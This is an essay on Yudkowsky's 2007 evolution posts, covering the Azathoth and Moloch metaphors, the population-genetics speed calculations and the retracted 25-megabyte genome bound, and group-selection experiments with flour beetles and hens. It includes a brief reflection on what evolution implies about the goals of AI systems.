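The comparison to Azathoth works well against the idea of evolution as a helpful spirit, because a reader who remembers it is unlikely to expect evolution to show elephants mercy. But the image also gives a personality to a process that has none. "Idiot" suggests a feeble mind where there is no mind at all, and the horror of Lovecraft's stories suggests a threat. A single name also obscures the fact that there are many separate evolutions. In the Barrett and Keil study that Yudkowsky cited in 2006, subjects humanized God even more than they humanized a computer, so a god may be a risky image for people who need to stop imagining a person.

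Yudkowsky himself slipped into treating natural selection as an agent when he closed *An Alien God* by saying that he liked having a creator he could outwit. People can act against what selection favored in their ancestors, for example by using contraception, but outwitting requires an opponent with a plan, and selection has none.

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) took the personality much further by giving Azathoth wishes. It compared human life to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in box B only if it foresees that the player will leave box A alone. The post argued that Azathoth created each reader because that reader was going to have many children, just as the predictor fills box B because the player is going to leave box A alone. In the post, Azathoth wants people to choose evil when morality conflicts with reproduction.

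The comparison fails because Newcomb's problem requires someone to forecast what this particular player will do, and nobody forecast how many children the reader would have. The reader exists because earlier people had children, and natural selection would have worked the same way whatever the reader goes on to decide. *An Alien God* describes human beings as the embodied history of which organisms did survive and reproduce, and that history contains no intention about what happens next.

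### From Azathoth to Moloch

Naming impersonal processes after gods became a habit on LessWrong. The site's page *Eldritch Analogies* lists such posts from 2007 to November 2025, including ones about Ra and Mot. The best-known example there is Moloch, from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the American blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for competition that destroys what the competitors value.

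One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats. At first food is plentiful, and the rats have time for art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to search for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and each still has only enough food to survive. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races and in industries where any firm that pays better wages goes bankrupt. In each case someone gives up a good thing for an advantage, which disappears once the others are forced to do the same.

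Alexander also defended the use of a god's name. Nobody thinks a demon causes these things, he wrote, but treating the system as an agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one. He applied Yudkowsky's phrase to culture as well. He used the ichneumon wasps to answer some conservatives' argument that old customs deserve respect because the societies that kept them survived. The wasps show that a process can preserve something that isn't good.

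Moloch differs from Azathoth in that most of Alexander's traps, though not the rats' island, are made up of people, who can listen. The elephants have nobody to plead with. A factory owner may agree that wages should be higher but be unable to raise them alone, so many people have to change at once, with some means of enforcing the agreement. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, replied that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume completely selfish behavior, and that reducing the selfishness to 95% would do much to let niceness win. Natural selection can't be changed this way, since genes cannot decide to be slightly less selfish.

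Alexander connected his gods to AI. He feared two outcomes. In one, a superintelligent machine pursues an arbitrary goal because its builders failed to direct it. In the other, which is close to Bostrom's 2004 scenario, copied human minds compete until they have edited out everything they once valued. Alexander hoped, much as Bostrom did, that a superintelligence with human values would end the competition for good.

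### What the example can show about AI

Natural selection produced the human brain without goodwill toward humans or anyone else. This single counterexample refutes the common assumption that anything able to design a brain must have some wisdom, and with it some goodwill. An AI's ability to produce excellent designs is therefore no evidence, taken alone, that it will treat people well.

But one case cannot show how often skill occurs without goodwill, and people choose what an AI should achieve, whereas nobody chose fitness as the criterion for natural selection. A commenter on *An Alien God* described a computer simulation in which clocks reproduced with random mutations and the accurate ones survived, and reported that clocks accurate to the second appeared in as few as 100 generations. That process had no more foresight than natural selection, yet it produced something useful to people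 because a person had made accuracy the test. The absence of a mind is therefore not enough to explain the elephant's death.

The elephant starves in pain because natural selection's criterion doesn't cover its last weeks. This part of the example carries over to AI. If builders choose a goal that omits something people care about, a system that pursues only that goal has no reason to protect the omitted thing, even where protecting it would be easy. How often builders will make such an omission and how much harm it will do depend on engineers and their methods, so the retina and the wasp aren't evidence about either.

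Builders can also change the criterion, acting as the advocate that elephants lack, if they notice what they left out while they still control the system and know how to specify it.

The persuasion test fits a finished AI less well. Natural selection has no mind that could understand a plea for mercy, but an advanced AI might understand one perfectly. It could agree that sparing someone would take almost no resources and still not do it, if nothing in its goals favored sparing people. Evolution cannot illustrate a listener that understands but does not care. A callous human is a closer model, although Yudkowsky used evolution precisely to stop readers from picturing a human.

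## How slow natural selection is: the 2007 calculations and their correction

On 3 November 2007, the day after *An Alien God* appeared, Yudkowsky published *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which calculated how slow natural selection is. He wrote that nobody has a good way to calculate the efficiency of human intelligence, but that natural selection is simple enough to measure. The essay's formulas come from population genetics and are still valid. The next day he added his own calculation of how much useful information a genome can hold, but a simulation he wrote to check it gave a different answer.

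### How long a useful gene takes to spread

Suppose that a new gene gives its carriers 3% more offspring than everyone else, so that s = 0.03, and that bad luck does not eliminate it early. Fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries the gene, then takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations, where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 100,000 the answer is 768 generations, and with N = 500,000 it is 875. Yudkowsky put the human population in hunter-gatherer times at a million. In a population of that size, a gene with a 1% advantage needs 2,763 generations, which is nearly 70,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

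The formula comes from compounding a small advantage. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to N, and each generation multiplies it by 1 + s, which is close to e^s when s is small. The gene is practically universal once the ratio reaches N to 1, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of N², which takes 2 ln(N)/s generations. Population size makes little difference, since doubling it adds only 46 generations for the gene with the 3% advantage, but halving the advantage doubles the time.

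A gene can spread only through reproduction. Yudkowsky compared this to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars on average, and repeat this until he had a million. By contrast, a real business with a good product can attract investors, and other firms will copy the product.

Most useful new genes never get that far. A new gene starts out in a single organism, which may die young or fail to mate. If the number of offspring follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events, a first carrier with an average of 1.03 offspring has a 36% chance of leaving none. Let P be the probability that the gene escapes extinction. It dies out only if the line of every one of the first carrier's offspring dies out, which means that

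1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P).

When s and P are small, this reduces to sP ≈ P²/2, so P ≈ 2s. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane published the result in 1927. A gene with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, has only a 6% chance of spreading.

The approximation holds when s is positive but small and the population is large enough that N times s is well above 1. It clearly fails for a gene that gives its carriers ten times as many offspring, since s is then 9 and the "probability" would be 18. A fuller formula, for N organisms that each carry two copies of every gene, is

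P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

For s = 0.03 in a population of a million, this gives 5.8%. In a population of only 50, a gene with a 0.1% advantage has about a 1.1% chance of fixation, compared with 1% for a gene with no effect on fitness. The shortcut 2s would give 0.2%, because it ignores how easily a gene can spread through a small population by luck alone.

A useful mutation that dies out can arise again. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per DNA base per generation, a given mutation arises about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million. If it has a 6% chance of spreading through the population each time, it must arise about 17 times on average before it spreads, which takes nearly 1,700 generations. That is longer than the 921 generations it then needs to spread.

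### A gene that depends on another gene

The 2006 chapter had shown that a gene gives little advantage while the genes it depends on are rare. In the new essay, Yudkowsky calculated how this affects the gene's chance of fixation. Gene B gives its carriers a 5% advantage if they also have gene A, and no advantage otherwise. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, B's chance of fixation is 10%.

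Yudkowsky concluded that the genes behind a complex adaptation spread one after another. Gene A takes a thousand generations to spread, then gene B, which depends on A, takes another thousand, then an improved version of A that depends on B takes a thousand more. A finished adaptation may need several million years. The process is somewhat faster than he made it sound, because A reaches half the population about halfway through its thousand generations, and from then on B has an average advantage of at least 2.5%. In a sexual species, genes that don't depend on each other can spread at the same time, because mating can bring together useful genes that arose in different organisms.

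Yudkowsky contrasted natural selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. A programmer can make a part in anticipation of another that doesn't exist yet, change several parts at once, learn from a single test and work out where a problem is. She can also post her code on the internet for others to use, whereas a new snake venom doesn't help foxes evolve. Yudkowsky recalled a dinner at which the biologist Cynthia Kenyon remarked that one hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. He added that, as far as biologists knew, evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel only three times.

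### The speed limit and the 25-megabyte bound

Yudkowsky argued in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that copying errors limit how much complexity natural selection can maintain, so the 3.85 billion years it has had do not imply that its total achievement exceeds anything people could match.

Yudkowsky first measured selection in bits, each of which halves the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, only two children on average can survive and reproduce. That is one in eight, or three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation. He took this step from a 1995 paper by the British researcher Robert Worden. Many mammals have more than four young per couple, the number that would give 1 bit, but selection does not reliably pick out the fittest, so he put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit. All the genes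 under selection in the population share that bit. If one gene gives a 50% advantage and another gives 1%, an organism with only the first will usually outreproduce an organism with only the second, and the weaker gene has to compete for the remaining selection.

Yudkowsky next used a rule that biologists summarize as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors add them. A mutation that kills every embryo disappears at once, while one that gives its bearer a 0.01% chance of dying may spread to 10,000 organisms before it kills any of them. Either way, each new mutation eventually causes about one death, counting a failure to reproduce as a death. Yudkowsky inferred that an unimportant DNA base takes as much selection to maintain as an important one.

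An organism's genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases and an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base picks up about one harmful mutation each generation, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly the most that 1 bit of selection could remove. Each base is one of four chemical letters and holds 2 bits, so the meaningful part of the genome could hold at most 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so about 97% of it would have to be junk.

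He thought that evolution had reached this limit within a hundred million generations of the start of multicellular life, and that for the last 600 million years it had been replacing old complexity with new instead of adding to the total.

The 25-megabyte figure mattered to people who wanted to build artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson first objected in the comments that a program can contain many more working bits than anyone chose individually. He dropped the objection when he saw that the argument rests on copying errors. If the argument was right, he wrote, then either computers should have an easier time surpassing evolution than one might think, or 25 megabytes is enough for almost anything. Yudkowsky joked in reply that it was a complete coincidence that he worked in artificial intelligence. Earlier in the thread, he had concluded that the brain's core learning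 algorithms had to be specifiable in 25 megabytes.

### The simulation that disagreed

A reader who posted as Fly found the weak point in the calculation before anyone ran a program. Fly described two stags, one with many good genes and one with many bad ones. When the second fails to mate, that single "death" removes many harmful genes at once. Yudkowsky granted that this might raise the limit considerably.

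Another reader pointed to a paper by the physicist David MacKay, who had found that sexual populations can maintain far more information than the rule suggests. Yudkowsky called the reasoning "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a short program to test it. Its simulated organisms mated at random, each couple had four children, and the better half of the children survived. At an error rate of 0.1 per base, Yudkowsky's original argument allowed 10 working bases, but the simulated population maintained 20.

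Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, rewrote the program to run faster. He simulated 1,000 organisms with 1,000 bases each and varied the error rate from 0.03 to 0.14. If the 2007 argument were correct, halving the error rate would double the number of working bases. In his results, the number rose with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the rate roughly quadrupled it, as long as the genome had room. Yudkowsky asked whether 300 generations had been enough for the population to settle, and Wei Dai ran the simulation for 5,000 with much the same result. At an error rate of 0.005, where the old argument allowed 200 working bases, about 947 of the 1,000 survived.

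A later commenter turned off sexual reproduction in Yudkowsky's program. At error rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the population maintained about 6, 12 and 27 bases. The number roughly doubled each time the error rate halved, as it should under the original argument. The argument was therefore a reasonable approximation for organisms that clone themselves. Yudkowsky had wrongly extended it to sexual species after being told that sexual reproduction made no difference to the speed limit.

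### Why one death can remove many mutations

According to the explanation later published in LessWrong's wiki, each mutation may indeed cause one death. The mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Organisms that carry more harmful mutations than average are more likely to die, and each of their deaths removes the extra mutations from the population.

The inverse-square law follows from a short calculation. Let a genome have G bases that matter, let f be the fraction of them that are broken in the average organism, and let u be the chance that a working base breaks in one generation. New errors then break uG(1 − f) bases per organism per generation. If random mating scatters the broken bases independently, the number per organism has a standard deviation of √(Gf(1 − f)). Now remove the worse half of the population. The better half of a bell curve has an average about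 0.8 standard deviations from the middle, so selection lowers the average number of broken bases by that amount. The population is stable when the losses and gains are equal:

uG(1 − f) = 0.8 √(Gf(1 − f)).

Write W for the number of working bases, G(1 − f). Squaring both sides and simplifying gives

W = 0.64 f / u².

Since f cannot exceed 1, the limit is 0.64/u². For Wei Dai's run with 1,000 bases and an error rate of 0.005, the equation gives 962 working bases, close to the 947 in his simulation. At the mammalian error rate of 10⁻⁸, the limit is 6.4 × 10¹⁵ bases, whereas Yudkowsky's earlier bound was 10⁸.

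The 2007 argument and the corrected model give very different results for the human genome. If all 3 billion bases mattered, each person would be born with about 30 newly broken ones. Under the 2007 argument this would be ruinous, because selection could remove only about one per generation. In the corrected model, the population settles at about 1,400 broken bases per person, with a standard deviation of about 37. Removing the worse half of each generation then lowers the average by 30, which cancels the new damage.

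This limit applies to an idealized population in which selection ranks every organism perfectly, the bases have small, independent effects, and mating mixes them freely. Lethal mutations don't fit the model, because each kills its bearer regardless of what else is in the genome. A species in which half the offspring receive a new lethal mutation can barely replace itself, whether or not it reproduces sexually.

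### What Yudkowsky withdrew and what he kept

Yudkowsky at first acknowledged that his program might contain a bug or rest on unrealistic assumptions. He later added a warning at the top of the post and a correction at the end. He withdrew the 25-megabyte figure and said the attempt to calculate a specific bound had been his own. He advised readers to cite only Williams's arguments and the findings of the Human Genome Project.

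He kept the broader view that selection has a speed limit and that genomes have a limit on complexity, and he offered three reasons. The Genome Project had found fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes, which seemed too few if all 3 billion bases were meaningful. Biologists don't observe species gaining thousands of bits per generation. And he saw no reason to think that a dog is more complex than a dinosaur, which fits Williams's view that such animals reached their limit long ago.

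None of these reasons establishes a limit. The number of protein-coding genes does not show how much of the remaining DNA controls when and where the body uses those genes. Wei Dai pointed out that species might gain information slowly because beneficial mutations are rare, rather than because of a limit. He also thought the comparison between dogs and dinosaurs could have many other explanations.

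### MacKay, Worden and the meaning of a bit

MacKay set out his model in a 1999 paper and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. Each organism has G genes or bases, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation. If offspring recombine their parents' genomes, it can gain on the order of √G bits because, as in the calculation above, the number of good bases in random genomes has a standard deviation of √G/2. For a genome of 10⁸ bases, this is thousands of bits per generation.

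Worden (2022), in a postscript to *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defended his limit of log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species with n offspring per couple, which MacKay had contradicted long before. Worden measures information in the traits of a whole species. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. He thinks MacKay never defined a comparable quantity and only counted good bases, which nobody could identify by looking at a genome.

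A puzzle that Wei Dai posted in 2007 shows why this matters. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions she knows nothing about, and Bob, who has the answer key, can send her a single bit. If he sends the answer to one question, she can expect 50.5 correct answers. If he instead tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, she can expect about 54, which is four more than she would get by guessing. In the same way, selection could correct many bases while supplying little information in the strict sense. Yudkowsky suspected that this might reconcile the two results.

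It doesn't reconcile them completely, because the inverse-square law also holds for information in the strict sense. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), Chris Watkins imagined a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce, and after many generations she releases them. A colleague outside catches one and reads its genome. The maximum amount of information she can send him this way is also the maximum that selection can put into a genome. For sexual flies, Watkins found that this maximum is about 0.115/u² bits, where u is the error rate. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸, that is about 10¹⁵ bits. For asexual flies the maximum is proportional to log(N)/u, which is far smaller.

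These figures have little bearing on any actual animal. The sexual maximum requires a population above about 1/(4u), or 25 million at the mammalian error rate. It also requires a genome of well over 10¹⁴ bases, so long that each base is barely more likely to be right than wrong. But Watkins's result does rule out a general law that limits sexual species to about 1/u meaningful bases.

Worden's other objection is that MacKay's model adds up the effects of genes. The parts of an eye or a chain of chemical reactions have to work together, and if one essential part fails, the rest may be useless. Worden is right that this makes the model unrealistic for complex organs, and the same difficulty holds back gene B. But his suggestion that fitness is more like a product than a sum matters less than he thinks, because selection in MacKay's model depends only on which organisms rank higher, and multiplying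 positive effects can produce the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The serious exceptions are genes that help in some combinations and do harm in others, or that are useless until the genes they depend on are present.

Worden also gave a worked example in which a species of fish evolves a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design information and improves fitness by 20%. The organ evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. At the start of a stage, one fish in 16 has the right traits by chance, and these take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations, so the species gains only 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes that the stages happen one after another. Worden, who acknowledged that the example was not rigorous, could think of no way in which sex would speed up the spread of a trait. Sex doesn't make any single trait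 spread faster, but if each stage helps independently, all ten can spread at once in a sexual population, and the organ evolves in about a tenth of the time.

Unlike Worden, other researchers have not dismissed MacKay. The 2024 paper *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits him with showing that selection acquires information faster with recombination than under asexual reproduction.

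### A general bound, and why weak selection is efficient

The most general treatment comes from three researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compared how a population evolves with selection to how it would evolve by mutation and chance alone. They defined genetic information as the difference between the two:

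D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where ψ is the probability of each outcome with selection and φ its probability without. If chance would leave any of the four letters at a site equally often, and selection always produces the same one, the site holds log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. If a site has two possible states and selection raises the chance of the better one from 50% to 67%, it holds less than a tenth of a bit.

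Selection requires some organisms to reproduce less than others. The researchers measured this cost of selection in bits too, and it is exactly 1 bit when half of a generation is killed. They proved that a population of N organisms can gain at most N bits of information per generation for each bit of cost, or 2N bits if selection acts on both parents. The earlier limits had allowed only one bit of information per bit of cost.

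Wei Dai had argued something similar in 2007. There are so many ways to choose half of a population of N organisms that specifying the choice takes about N bits. Yudkowsky answered that this was not the information that ends up in the gene pool. Both points matter. The ceiling is proportional to N, but selection approaches it only when its effect on each gene is weak. Most of the cost of strong selection goes to hurrying a gene to fixation along a path it would almost never take by chance, but only the end result counts as stored information. In the extreme case, where only carriers of one gene breed, the population gains one bit per unit of cost, which matches the older work.

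The same holds for keeping information a species already has. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 sexual organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version that differed in fitness by 1%. Selection maintained about 88 bits in total, at about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, compared with the roughly 1,400 that strong selection would maintain at the same mutation rate. Each gene was only slightly more likely to be the good version than it would be by chance, but together the genes shifted the whole organism far from what chance would produce. Without recombination, selection could maintain less information.

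In theory, natural selection can add information to a genome quickly. With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest cost of selection, the bound allows 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. They also say more work is needed to determine how much information a real genome contains.

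Aaronson had noted in 2007 that the 25-megabyte bound made a testable prediction: no organism should have more functional DNA than that. A 2014 study that Hledík and colleagues cite found signs of selection on 8.2% of the human genome, or about 250 million bases, two and a half times Yudkowsky's limit of 10⁸. This finding fits his bet that most of the genome is junk better than it fits the calculation behind the bet, though regions without detectable selection could still hold a good deal of information spread thinly across many bases.

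### Was evolution slow because selection was weak?

Two weeks after the speed-limit post, Yudkowsky warned in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* that 20 generations of artificial selection would not produce anything like a butterfly. A commenter who introduced himself as an evolutionary biologist thought this emphasis on slowness was misplaced. He was probably R. Ford Denison of the University of Minnesota, because he mentioned a 2003 review article and a forthcoming book on "Darwinian Agriculture", and Denison published a book with that title in 2012.

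He wrote that multicellular organisms took most of life's history to appear mainly because little selection favored them. Under strong selection, primitive multicellularity can evolve quickly in a laboratory. He cited a 1998 paper on a single-celled predator that selects for prey living in colonies, and said that his own laboratory was working on the question.

Denison and other biologists, led by William Ratcliff, published *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* in 2012. They grew ordinary single-celled yeast in tubes of liquid. Each day they let the tubes stand, then moved only the fastest-sinking yeast to fresh liquid. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations. The clusters formed because new cells stayed attached to their parents, and reproduced when branches broke off.

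This result is consistent with Yudkowsky's formula, in which the time to fixation depends inversely on s. When s is large, the exact version is 2 ln(N)/ln(1 + s). If clusters left twice as many offspring as single cells, they could take over a population of 100 million in about 53 generations. The 768 generations in his essay came from assuming a 3% advantage.

The experiment confirms that the first step can be fast. It cannot explain why the step took so long in nature, where no experimenter was discarding the yeast at the top of the tube. The step was also easy, because later work traced the clusters to the loss of a single gene that helps new cells separate. Breaking one gene is much simpler than building an organ whose parts all depend on each other, and stronger selection does little to spread gene B while gene A is missing.

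### Natural selection and engineers

Without the 25-megabyte bound, Yudkowsky has no mathematical argument that billions of years of selection must have accumulated less information than people suppose. But the three billion bases of the human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes, however efficiently selection works. The inherited instructions for a brain could therefore be up to 30 times as long as he calculated and still fit easily on an ordinary computer, leaving aside whatever the cell contributes by reading them.

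Selection also remains slow when measured in years. The hypothetical rate of 600 bits per generation is 75 bytes, which for humans is about one line of program code every 25 years. Even MacKay's rate for a genome of 10⁸ bases is about a page of text per generation. The comparison is rough, because a bit in a genome may have more or less effect than a bit in a program, but the gap between selection and a human programmer is too wide for even a large error to close.

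The correction changes the picture of selection as improving one gene at a time. A sexual population can efficiently improve thousands of genes at once if each helps a little by itself. An engineer who had to adjust thousands of settings with small effects might do well to copy this method. Her advantage is greatest where parts depend on each other, because she can design a part before the one it depends on exists. That advantage never depended on the 25-megabyte bound, and Yudkowsky relied on it again in 2008 when he argued that an AI could be a faster designer than either evolution or people.

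## Mistaken forecasts of selection: restrained predators, beetles and hens

Before 1966, several respected biologists believed that predators limit their own breeding so that they don't eat all their prey and starve. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky named Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among them. He had recommended evolutionary biology to people thinking about AI because of experts' past mistakes in the field, and he examined this mistake most closely.

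Such beliefs were common at the time. According to the Wikipedia article *Group selection*, the naturalist Konrad Lorenz held that animals behave "for the good of the species", but he did not study in the field how their behavior affected survival. In 1962, Wynne-Edwards proposed group selection as the mechanism, in which whole groups, not only individuals, differ in their success.

### Why restraint disappears within a group

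Suppose that 99% of the foxes in a population restrain their breeding and so leave 3% fewer cubs than the other foxes. The rabbits they spare feed the cubs of unrestrained foxes as well as their own. The ratio of restrained to unrestrained foxes therefore shrinks by 3% each generation, and the two kinds are equally common after about 151 generations. This happens even if every fox would have more to eat in a population where all held back.

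A reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* objected that elephants and lions have few young at a time, so something must be restraining them. Individual selection can explain this, because having fewer young can leave more survivors. A bird that lays eight small eggs, each with a 30% chance of survival, can expect 2.4 surviving young, while one that lays four large eggs, each with a 70% chance, can expect 2.8. Yudkowsky told another reader that Williams had found that apparent cases of restraint in nature closely matched what was best for the individual. The disputed kind of restraint would require a fox to give up surviving offspring so that other foxes' cubs could eat.

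### When group selection can win

A gene for restraint can still spread if foxes live in groups that mostly keep apart. Groups with many restrained foxes might suffer fewer famines and send out more young to settle land where other groups have died out.

Take two groups of 100 foxes, with 80 restrained foxes in one and 20 in the other. Let an unrestrained fox leave one offspring in a group with no restrained members and two in a group where nearly everyone is restrained, with other groups in proportion. A restrained fox leaves 0.03 fewer than an unrestrained fox in the same group. The next generation looks like this:

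| | Mostly restrained group | Mostly unrestrained group | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Restrained offspring | 141.6 | 23.4 | 165 |
| Unrestrained offspring | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Restrained share after | 79.7% | 19.6% | 55.6% |

Restrained foxes lose ground in both groups but gain in the population as a whole, because the group with more of them grows faster. Yudkowsky gave the general condition for this as

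C/B < F_ST.

C is the loss to an animal that practices altruism, and B is the gain to those that receive it. F_ST measures population structure as the average relatedness between a randomly chosen animal and a randomly chosen neighbor, where a neighbor is any other fox that benefits from the first animal's restraint. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of foxes and 1 when each group contains only one kind. With two kinds in groups of equal size, F_ST is the variance across groups in one kind's share, divided by p(1 − p), where p is that kind's share of the whole population. In the example, F_ST is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. C/B is only 0.03, well below F_ST, so restraint spreads easily.

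In nature, groups seldom stay this different, because foxes that move to another group and breed there make the two groups more alike. Yudkowsky cited a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism costs 3% of fitness, purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones, and newcomers from another group replace 20% of the animals that die. Altruists and selfish animals both persisted. Selfish animals took over completely when the groups had 50 members or when the cost rose to 6%. When the benefit fell by half, they either took over completely or became a large majority. At costs above 10%, altruism could survive only in groups of about five, which Yudkowsky thought implausible for foxes.

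A textbook approximation helps explain these results. If groups have N members that each carry two copies of every gene, and a share m of each generation comes from elsewhere, then

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 4Nm).

For groups of 25 with 20% newcomers, this gives an F_ST of about 4.8%, slightly more than the C/B of 3%. Groups of 50 bring F_ST down to 2.4%, which is too low. Doubling the cost or halving the benefit raises C/B to 6%, which is too high. The formula matches the simulation only roughly, since the simulation is a different model and is stricter about small groups. In the formula, the result also depends heavily on the share of newcomers, which Yudkowsky kept at 20%. With 5%, F_ST would be about 17%, and altruism could survive much higher costs.

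In Yudkowsky's account, observation did more than mathematics to settle the dispute. The predators didn't restrain their breeding, and populations of predators and prey crash all the time. But he cited no field study and admitted he had forgotten which species the biologists had argued about.

### Wade's flour beetles

Ten years after Williams's book, the American biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in a laboratory. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) describes the experiment. Wade kept separate populations of the red flour beetle and, every 37 days, chose which of them would found the next ones. In some lines he favored the populations with the most adults, and in others those with the fewest. A control series, in which he did not select among populations, showed how individual selection within populations affected population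 size.

After nine rounds, or about 11 months, populations averaged 178 adults in the lines selected for large size and 20 in the lines selected for small size, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

Yudkowsky described only the selection for small populations. He wrote that the beetles did not restrain their breeding and that adults instead evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". His account contrasts memorably with the peaceful foxes the earlier biologists had imagined, but it simplifies what happened.

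Besides cannibalism, Wade found changes in fecundity, development time and body weight, so some populations may have become small partly for other reasons. Goldsby and colleagues report more cannibalism in the lines selected for small populations and less in the lines selected for large ones, which supports Yudkowsky's main point. Yet the averages in Wade's 1976 paper don't show that selection for small populations made adults more cannibalistic. Adults from the small lines ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than control adults, and at about the same rate as adults from the large lines. These averages pool many populations and may hide a few in which cannibalism was common. The control beetles had also been evolving, and individual selection may have favored those that ate their neighbors' young.

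The detail about female larvae seems to confuse the cannibals with their victims. Wade's abstract mentions cannibalism but not the sex of the victims. According to *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025), larvae and adults of this species, mainly adult females, eat eggs and pupae. In *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae* (Flinn and Campbell, 2012), adult females ate about seven eggs over four days and adult males ate only two, while larvae ate 12.

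Wade's experiment also differs from the situation Wynne-Edwards had in mind, because Wade selected populations for having few adults, whatever the reason. In the wild, a fox population would have to gain something from being small, such as a lasting supply of rabbits, and found more new populations than its rivals as a result. A population of foxes that ate each other's cubs might have no such advantage. The experiment therefore can't show what selection for avoiding famine would produce. It does show that a population can become small in several ways, and a biologist who considers only smaller litters overlooks most of them.

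### Group selection since Wade

Yudkowsky left out half of Wade's result, which was that selection for large populations also worked. If Goldsby and colleagues are right about cannibalism, this selection produced beetles that ate fewer of each other's young, the kind of outcome the earlier biologists would have liked. Group selection can produce restraint or cannibalism, depending on which groups have the advantage.

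In the essay, Yudkowsky acknowledged that group selection had later returned in a different form. He accepted that biologists must include the effects of population structure or their calculations will be wrong, and that evolved ways of enforcing cooperation "change the game entirely". When the editor of an economics journal pointed him to the newer theory in the comments on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he replied that he had already mentioned it. But he presented the revival as a qualification to a story about foolish biologists, and a reader could easily miss how much the theory had changed.

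Modern multilevel selection theory accounts for selection both within and between groups, as in the table about foxes. The traditional case against group selection is that groups usually differ less than individuals do and replace each other more slowly. That reasoning assumes that the effects of genes add up. But a gene's effect on an animal can depend on which animals it lives with, and Wade's beetles responded to group selection more strongly than the models predicted. Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an account by an advocate of the theory.

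These experiments cannot show how often group selection matters in nature, because the experimenters formed the groups, kept them apart and decided which would reproduce. Most biologists still doubt that group selection is important in the wild. But population structure can reduce selfish behavior even when nobody chooses among groups. Indian meal moths evolved lower rates of cannibalism in environments where they could not disperse far and so were more likely to meet relatives.

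Goldsby and colleagues tested the effect of movement between groups with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The programs lived in 400 groups. A program that performed the most complex of five logical tasks ran four times as fast as one that performed none, while a program that performed one of the simplest ran twice as fast, so individual selection within a group favored the most complex task. They also repeatedly drew five groups at random and copied the one that performed the widest variety of tasks.

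With selection both within and between groups, groups evolved to perform an average of 4.5 of the five tasks. With selection only within groups, the average was 0.8. Group selection helped less when offspring could land in other groups. The average fell to 3.0 tasks when 5% did, and to about 2 when 20% did.

In groups with several lineages, programs from the lineages with the best-rewarded tasks also restrained their reproduction, which allowed the other lineages to survive. This restraint is close to what Wynne-Edwards expected of predators. It evolved because the researchers copied successful groups whole and, in the main experiment, let no newcomers join them. Few wild animals live in such conditions.

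### Breeding hens for life in a shared cage

Later in November 2007, Yudkowsky returned to group selection in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, which discussed an experiment on hens. He explained that breeders usually chose the hens that laid the most eggs, or those hens' parents. This increased egg production, but a hen may lay more than her neighbors because she pecks them away from food and reduces their output. Commercial hens had become so aggressive that farmers had to trim their beaks or house them separately to stop them from killing each other.

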